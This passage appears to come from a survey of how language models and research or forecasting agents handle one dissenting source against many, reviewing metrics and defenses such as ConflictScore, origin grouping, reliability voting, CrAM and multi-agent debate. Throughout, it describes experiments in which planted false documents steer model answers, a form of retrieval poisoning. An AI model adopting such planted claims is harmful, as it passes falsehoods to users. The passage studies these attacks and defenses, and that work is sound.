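The audit shows that the casein page decided many of the replies. Whether it should have depends on how strong its evidence is, which re-running the model cannot measure.

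If we treat the shares of replies as probabilities, the page raised the probability that milk makes a cold worse from 10% to 60%. The odds rose from 1:9 to 3:2, a factor of 13.5. The page should have a likelihood ratio close to 1, and even a generous 1.5 would have raised the probability only to about 14%, so the rise to 60% is a clear override.

Now suppose that the ten pages and the 40 replies are the same, except that the dissenting page reports a careful trial whose result deserves a likelihood ratio of 20. The probability should then rise from 10% to 69%, so a model that reaches only 60% has given the trial slightly too little weight. Both audits would show an influence of 50 points.

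The share of replies giving each answer is also only a rough measure of the model's belief, because a tiny change in belief near 50% could switch every reply. It is better to ask for a probability in every run and compare the average probabilities as well as the replies.

Someone still has to supply the correct ratio. Experimenters can build it into the task, as Li and colleagues did with coin tosses, or use a task such as *DRNoise*, where the records determine the answer. For real web pages, a person has to judge how reliable each page is and which pages share an origin, preferably before seeing the model's answer. This gives only a rough range, but that is often enough. In the first audit, any correct ratio below about 10 would mean the page had too much influence.

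### Scoring the finished answer

Repeated runs are expensive, and a reader who has only the reply and its sources can't do them. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, propose a measure that works on the finished text. A language model splits the reply into small factual claims and labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. Two scores follow:

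count score = claims with documents on both sides / all claims

ratio score = average over claims of *C* / (*S* + *C*)

where *S* is the number of documents that support a claim and *C* the number that contradict it. Lower is better for both. A document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it, so a claim that acknowledges both sides can win support from both.

In the dairy example, "Skip milk when you have a cold" has one supporting page and nine contradicting ones, so its ratio score is 0.9. "Milk is fine with a cold" gets 0.1. Both answers get a count score of 1, so only the ratio score shows whether an answer sided with one page or with nine. "Milk is fine for most people, though some sources advise against it" should get 0 on both measures. "Sources disagree about milk" should also get 0 on both, even though it is false balance.

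Liu and colleagues tested whether the method could identify which of 2,293 claims had evidence on both sides, using claims and documents from existing datasets. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method found 90% of the conflicts labeled in the datasets, and 98% of the conflicts it reported matched those labels. The researchers examined 50 of the errors and attributed 28 to wrong or outdated labels. Another 11 involved documents that contradicted themselves. These results are good evidence that the method detects conflicts, but they don't show whether a lower score means a better reply.

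They then had three models write 100 reports each from conflicting web passages. About half the claims in the reports had documents on both sides, and the average ratio score was 0.15 to 0.17, so on average at most about a third of the relevant documents disagreed with a contested claim. These reports therefore mostly sided with the larger group of documents, although the generous rule for partial support inflates that group.

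The method can't detect every kind of override. The formula leaves out irrelevant documents, so an invented claim with one source and no contradiction, such as the planted Disney fine, would get a perfect score of 0. A claim about a whole country may also pass if the labeling model counts a report on one town as partial support. The scores measure how a reply compares with its sources, not what caused it. A model that would have given the same reply without any sources would get the same score as one that changed its answer because of a single page.

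The program can also make a fair summary look one-sided when it splits a reply into claims. "One study found harm, but nine found none" is fair, but split in two it looks like two one-sided statements, and some document contradicts each of them. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is why detailed instructions to attribute every view sometimes made the scores worse. The number of checks is another limit, because the program checks every claim against every document. A report with 40 claims and 50 sources needs 2,000 checks.

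Finally, the score counts every document equally, whatever its reliability or origin. If the nine dairy pages were copies of one mistaken article and the tenth reported a careful trial, the correct reply would score 0.9. The same weakness appeared when Liu and colleagues gave models the detected conflicts and asked them to answer again. This raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points on a set of questions about common misconceptions, though part of the gain came from the added instructions alone. But one model had correctly answered that chewing gum is legal in Singapore and only importing and selling it are illegal. After reviewing the conflict, it switched to the wrong answer because several authoritative-looking documents said that chewing gum was against the law.

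## Ways to reduce the influence of a lone source

A designer can try to reduce a lone source's influence before the model reads the documents, while it generates an answer, or after it has written one. Researchers usually judge these methods by how often the model still follows a false document. A method should also let a lone source change the answer when that source is right, but few experiments have tested this.

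### Grouping pages by origin

*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) describes how a system can combine pages that repeat one story before the model reads anything. Suppose a search on milk and colds returns six pages. Four carry the same wire story, and one of them adds a doctor's comment. The fifth reports a trial, and the sixth is the casein page.

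1. A separate program, or a person, labels the pages by origin: A, A, A, A, B and C.
2. Within group A, the system deletes the repeated text, which leaves the wire story and the doctor's comment.
3. It joins these two passages into one record.
4. It gives the model three records, one per origin, instead of six.

If a reporter rang the doctor separately, the comment has an origin of its own and should become a fourth record.

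In symbols, the evidence passed to the model is

*E* = sum over groups *G* of *a*(distinct passages in *G*)

where *a* is a group's contribution, which has a fixed upper limit. Another exact copy changes nothing. New text from the same origin can change the group's contribution but can't lift it above the limit. This guarantee covers only what the model receives. The model may still give a long record more weight than a short one.

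Liu and colleagues showed four small open models 160 words from one document, either as a single record or as four records of 40 words, with the words in the same order. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. When the 160 words came from four separate sources, merging them into one record lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points.

Some of this effect came from formatting, because each extra record added its own header and label. When both versions had identical headers and the same length, the effect shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points. In ordinary systems, extra records bring extra headers, so the larger figures are probably closer to what users would get.

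Wrongly merging sources can increase a lone source's influence, which grouping is meant to reduce. If the system mistakes nine independent dairy pages for copies and merges them, it weighs the casein page against one opposing record instead of nine.

Even correct grouping doesn't help with every model. In another test, four texts in different genres promoted an invented product, all based on one marketing brief. Joining the texts instead of showing them separately lowered support for the product by 10 to 27 points in three models, but raised it by 4 points in Mistral-7B. When the four texts had separate origins, wrongly joining them lowered support in three models and raised it by 4 points in Qwen3-8B. That 4-point increase is an average, and the effect depended heavily on the order of the records. Joining the texts lowered support by 41 points in one order and raised it by 50 in the reverse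 order.

Once the groups are known, the method needs no extra model calls and shortens the model's input. Finding the groups is the hard part. Programs that look for shared wording missed every group in the marketing test. A program that compares sentence vectors found them all, but the texts followed rigid templates, so it might do much worse on real news.

Sometimes the text alone can't show whether two sources are independent. Two newspapers might print the same sentence about a minister's resignation because each called the ministry, or because one copied the other. Liu and colleagues prove that no rule that uses only the text can be right in both cases.

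Grouping helps a correct dissenting source when the majority consists of copies. In the earlier example of ten reports against one, it would reduce the ten copies to a single record. The model would still need another way to recognize that the dissenting report is much stronger than the remaining record.

### Voting by reliability

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) tried to score each source's reliability. They had a model answer each question several times, using one source's documents each time. Their program discarded answers that the documents didn't support, grouped answers with the same meaning, and took a weighted vote.

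The weights come from a set of test questions, and nobody has to look up the correct answers. Every source starts with a weight of 1. The program takes a vote on each question, then sets a source's reliability *w* to the share of its answers that matched the winning ones, leaving out "I don't know". The new weight is

*v* = *N* × *w* − 1

where *N* is the number of sources, which is also the largest number of different answers they could give. A source that guesses at random among *N* answers would match about 1/*N* of the time and get a weight of zero. The program repeats the vote with the new weights until they settle.

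In one of the paper's examples, the lone source is right. Six sources were asked when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* would return. Three gave no answer, two gave November 2018, and one correctly gave November 2017. The lone source had an estimated reliability of 0.89, and the other two had 0.26 and 0.32. With *N* = 6, the formula gives the lone source a weight of 4.34 and the other two a combined 1.48, so it selects the correct answer, whereas a simple majority would have chosen 2018.

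But the formula underweights excellent sources. Suppose that six answers are possible, a source with a reliability of 0.99 gives one answer, and two sources with reliabilities of 0.6 agree on another. The two weaker sources win the vote by 5.2 to 4.94. If the sources are independent and all wrong answers are equally likely, Bayes' rule favors the better source's answer by about 9 to 1.

In a test with nine sources, Hwang and colleagues made up to seven of them mostly false. Weighted voting remained accurate, while simple majority voting often chose wrong answers once more than four sources were false. The researchers also estimated the reliability of two politicians and an account on X by checking claims against Google News. The estimates were 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, compared with 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74 from human fact-checking.

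The method works less well on specialized topics, where there are few other sources to compare. It also measures reliability by agreement with the vote, so a reporter who is right when all the others make the same mistake is rated less reliable. And it doesn't account for scope. A town newspaper that reports accurately on local pharmacies would get a high weight, which the system might then apply to a question about the whole country.

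Answering separately from each of 1,000 sources took 1,000 model calls per question. The researchers reduced this to an average of 8.7 by starting with the most reliable source and stopping once four sources had produced relevant answers. Accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%, but the system never consults any relevant source after the fourth, even if it is the only one with the right answer.

### Turning down attention

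Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CrAM*, changed how the model reads. A model's attention mechanism consists of many parts called heads, each with its own set of weights. CrAM multiplies the weights on a document's tokens by

(*s* − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

where *s* is the document's credibility score, and then rescales the weights so that they still sum to 1. It does this only in the heads that contributed most to wrong answers on 100 trial questions. Changing every head instead lowered accuracy by at most about 4 points in two of the three models they tested, but by about 13 to 15 points in Llama3-8B.

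In the main test, each question came with four Wikipedia passages and one false document. The table shows the share of trivia questions answered correctly when GPT-3.5 supplied the credibility scores.

| Model | No defense | Scores written in the prompt | Low-scoring documents removed | CrAM | No false document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.7% | 49.5% | 52.1% | 55.3% |
| Llama2-13B | 28.0% | 20.5% | 54.4% | 56.2% | 62.5% |
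| Llama3-8B | 36.8% | 49.5% | 57.7% | 62.2% | 64.3% |

Writing the scores in the prompt helped one model a lot, helped another slightly, and made the third worse. Removing documents recovered most of the lost accuracy, and CrAM gained another 2 to 5 points. Removing a document can also remove useful text. For example, a document that falsely denies that Röntgen won the first Nobel Prize in Physics still mentions his name, which is the right answer.

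CrAM's formula always gives the lowest-scoring document a multiplier of zero. If four documents score 9 out of 10 and a careful dissenting one scores 8, the selected heads ignore the dissenting document. The lone document in the experiment was always false, so the results couldn't reveal this problem. CrAM also needs access to the model's internal weights, which users of commercial models don't have, and every document must be scored first.

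These two methods date from 2024 and 2025 and were tested on models that are long out of date. By 2026, several researchers had turned from the credibility of single sources to repetition and shared origins. Liu and colleagues cite a training method from *Whose Facts Win?* that makes models respond to a repeated statement almost as they would if it appeared once. They also cite a proposal by Rahadi from August 2026 to estimate how many independent reports a collection contains and give less weight to clusters of copies.

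### Telling an agent to check

The easiest remedy to try is an instruction in the prompt. In *DRNoise*, GPT-5.4 solved 12 of 100 tasks with the false article present, and 28 when a general instruction told it to verify the evidence. Two more specific instructions, which told the agent to distinguish summaries from the underlying records, raised the number to 67 and 64, compared with 81 without the article. The share of correct answers that changed to the article's answer fell from 84% to 69% with the general instruction, and to about 20% with the specific ones.

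GPT-5.4 can evidently do the checking if someone tells it what to check. But the specific instructions describe the kind of document the researchers planted, so a designer who doesn't know the problem in advance should expect a smaller gain. The researchers call these instructions probes of what the agent can recover, not defenses. The records in these tasks are also always right. Elsewhere, an agent with the same instructions might wrongly reject an accurate summary because the records it finds are old or incomplete.

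Zhu and colleagues tried a more general instruction with the research system DeerFlow and three language models. They told the agent to treat its findings as unverified until corroborated, to support important claims with primary or independent sources, and to qualify or omit claims with only weak evidence. The share of reports that adopted the false conclusion fell from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model.

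An agent that followed that instruction would also leave out many true reports. The first article about a real resignation has no corroboration, and the first trial to overturn a common belief conflicts with most published work. The adoption rate measures only false conclusions, so it doesn't show how often an agent leaves out true reports.

Prompt wording alone has clear limits. Zhang and Stadie's forecasting prompt already contained a warning about unreliable evidence, and Lu and Zhang's forecaster discounted base rates even when it mentioned them.

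### Keeping a running belief

A forecasting agent can also write down its current view after every search. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) had an agent keep a short record of its probability, its confidence, the main evidence on each side and the open questions. The agent updated this record at each of up to ten steps, and the system averaged five separate runs.

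Adding the record cut the average squared error on 200 prediction-market questions from about 0.045 to 0.025 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.044 to 0.028 for Gemini 3 Flash, but made no clear difference for GPT-5.4. It had little effect on any of the three models for questions about data series, such as share prices. Giving the agent a historical base rate for those questions also had almost no effect, apparently because the agent found better data in its searches.

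None of the questions involved a planted document, so the experiment measured general accuracy rather than resistance to a lone source. One of Murphy's examples suggests that the record doesn't prevent large swings. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, and it did not. In one run, the agent put the probability at 5% after its first search, then raised it to 65% after learning about the executive order on the name and Google Maps' label change. That multiplied the odds by about 35, although neither fact concerned WorldAtlas's own maps.

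The agent later found that the site used fixed map images, which someone would have to redraw by hand, and it finished at 28%. The four other runs did not find this and averaged about 64%. Averaging all five gave 57%, which put the combined forecast on the wrong side of 50%. Averaging improved accuracy over the whole set, but here the four other runs outweighed the one that had accounted for the fixed images.

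Murphy also tried applying Bayes' rule explicitly. A model rated how typical each set of search results would be if the answer were yes and if it were no, on a scale from 0 to 10. The program then multiplied the odds by

[(*r*(yes) + 0.5) / (*r*(no) + 0.5)]^*α*

where *r* is the rating. An *α* below 1 reduces the effect of each search, because results from different searches overlap. On 80 questions, the best version had an average squared error of 0.117, compared with 0.088 for the ordinary written record and 0.136 for ignoring the search results altogether. Asking the model directly for a likelihood ratio worked worse still, because the ratios were too large and often pointed the wrong way.

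The explicit version limits how much one search can change the odds. The largest possible ratio of ratings is 10.5/0.5, or 21, and the best version used *α* = 0.35, so no single search could multiply the odds by more than 21^0.35, or about 2.9. This cap would keep one false article from reversing a firm forecast. But it would also limit the careful outlet's report of a minister's resignation to a ratio of 2.9, when the report warranted 90,000.

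### Giving agents different documents

Debate among several agents might expose a weak source, but only if the agents don't all start from the same evidence. Wang and colleagues, who wrote the question about the two Michael Jordans, give each document to a separate agent, which answers from that document alone. Another model, the aggregator, combines the answers and explains its choice. The agents then read that explanation and can revise their answers, for up to three rounds.

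On a set of questions with altered documents, this raised the share answered correctly from 27% to 43% for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 38.5% to 58% for Qwen2.5-72B. On the harder questions with uneven support, such as the one about Michael Jordan, the gain was only 2 to 6 percentage points. With six documents and three rounds, answering a question takes up to 21 model calls instead of one.

The debate method also helps preserve a correct answer that only one document supports. In one test, each question had two correct answers, one supported by a single document and the other by one to three. As the support became more uneven, the ordinary method's score fell by up to 8%, and the debate method's score fell less. The ordinary method's score probably fell because the model increasingly left out the answer supported by a single document.

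But the debate method also assigns an agent to a false document, and it assigns nine agents to nine copies of the same article. When Wang and colleagues tested one to three false documents against two correct answers, each supported by one document, the ordinary method's score fell by 46%. The debate method's score also fell but remained higher. Grouping copies before assigning agents should help, though the experiment didn't test grouping and debate together.

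Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, instead split up to 20 documents per question among three forecasting agents. All three read the half that best matched the question, and the program divided the rest among them, so with 20 documents each agent read 13 or 14. The agents then exchanged their reasons and the documents they had cited, but not their probabilities. After a second round, the system averaged their forecasts.

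The reasoning behind the split is that averaging cancels only errors that differ. If *ρ* is the share of documents that everyone reads, and shared and private documents produce errors of equal size, then a simple model gives

correlation between two agents' errors = *ρ*² / [*ρ*² + (1 − *ρ*)²]

If three agents all read the same documents, the correlation between their reports is 1, and they are worth no more than one agent. If they share half their documents, the correlation is 0.5, and by the earlier formula for correlated reports they are worth 1.5 independent agents. Real agents add less than this, because they run on the same language model and share its mistakes.

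In one of the paper's examples, three agents with identical evidence all relied on the same misleading document, and their joint forecast had a squared error of 0.46. When the evidence was divided among the agents, one kept an independent reading and persuaded the others, which reduced the error to 0.07. Across 250 prediction-market questions, the paper's method had an average error of 0.158, 13% lower than the best competing method's. On a second set of 231 questions, its average error was 0.201, 18% lower than the best competing method's.

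About 9 points of each improvement came before a final adjustment to the forecasts, but dividing the documents may not have produced those 9 points. On the first set, hiding the probabilities was enough, since agents that read everything but exchanged only reasons and citations did just as well, with an error of 0.1649 compared with 0.1647. On the second set, dividing the documents clearly reduced the error, to 0.221 compared with 0.243.

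The competing methods were also weak. Always forecasting the overall share of yes outcomes would have beaten all of them on both sets, although a real forecaster wouldn't know that share in advance.

Dividing the documents among agents takes little compute. Three agents made six calls over two rounds and read about 20% less text than in a standard debate. A random split was almost as accurate as one based on relevance, so a designer could divide even the most relevant documents among the agents. A dramatic article would then often start with only one agent, but once that agent cited it, the others would receive it in full.

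The final adjustment works much less well when the dissenting source is right. Because models tend to overestimate the chance of a yes, it moves every average toward 30%, by half the distance if the average is above 30% and by a fifth if it is below. An average of 90% becomes 60%, and 100% becomes 65%. This improves the score when most of the events don't happen, as was the case in both sets of questions. But the system could never put the chance of a resignation above 65%, even if several outlets had confirmed it.

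### Checking the finished report

A system can also check a report after writing it. Zhu and colleagues gave DeerFlow's reports to another agent, built on the same language model, which searched for evidence on each claim and revised the text. This splits the work into focused checks, which models do best; the same models had rejected these planted documents when asked about them directly.

| Defense | Reports adopting the false conclusion, across three models |
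|---|---|
| None | 60% to 76% |
| Instruction to verify during research | 37% to 57% |
| Claim-by-claim check afterward | 20% to 58% |
| Both | 15% to 62% |

For DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B, the two defenses worked best together. But for Intern-S1-Pro, using both gave 62%, compared with 57% for the instruction alone and 58% for the check alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the checker, which searched the same collection, found the planted documents again and accepted them. That is plausible, but with 100 reports in each condition, a difference of four or five may be chance.

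A checker would be more independent if it searched elsewhere or was built on a different model. Either way, longer reports need more searches, because each claim needs at least one. The check can also remove true claims. If only one page supports a new finding, a search for confirmation finds either nothing or older pages that disagree.

### The first true report

Zhang and Stadie measured the side effects of two defenses in forecasting: filtering, which removes passages that look unreliable, and partitioned retrieval, which keeps one article from reaching every part of the system. On news with no planted articles, the two defenses together discarded 39% of the genuine passages and changed 29% of the decisions. Some of those decisions would have changed anyway, since re-running the systems changed 9% to 18%. A determined attacker can defeat both defenses.

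Whether blocking false lone reports justifies losing some true ones depends on how often lone reports are true and how harmful it is to miss one. Suppose a filter blocks 80% of false lone reports and 40% of true ones. If 10 of every 100 lone reports are true, the filter blocks 72 false reports and 4 true ones. It is worth using unless missing a true report is more than 18 times as harmful as believing a false one. If half of the lone reports are true, it blocks 40 false reports and 20 true ones, and the threshold drops to 2 times.

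The threshold therefore varies with the subject. Most lone claims that milk worsens a cold probably repeat folklore, and a reader who misses a true one loses little. A lone report that some batches of a drug are contaminated may also be false, but ignoring a true one could be fatal.

Waiting for a second source has a similar drawback. When a minister resigns, a system that requires two independent sources will wrongly name her as the minister until another outlet confirms the news. The same rule prevents errors when a lone report is false, but the system can't distinguish between the two cases when the report first appears.
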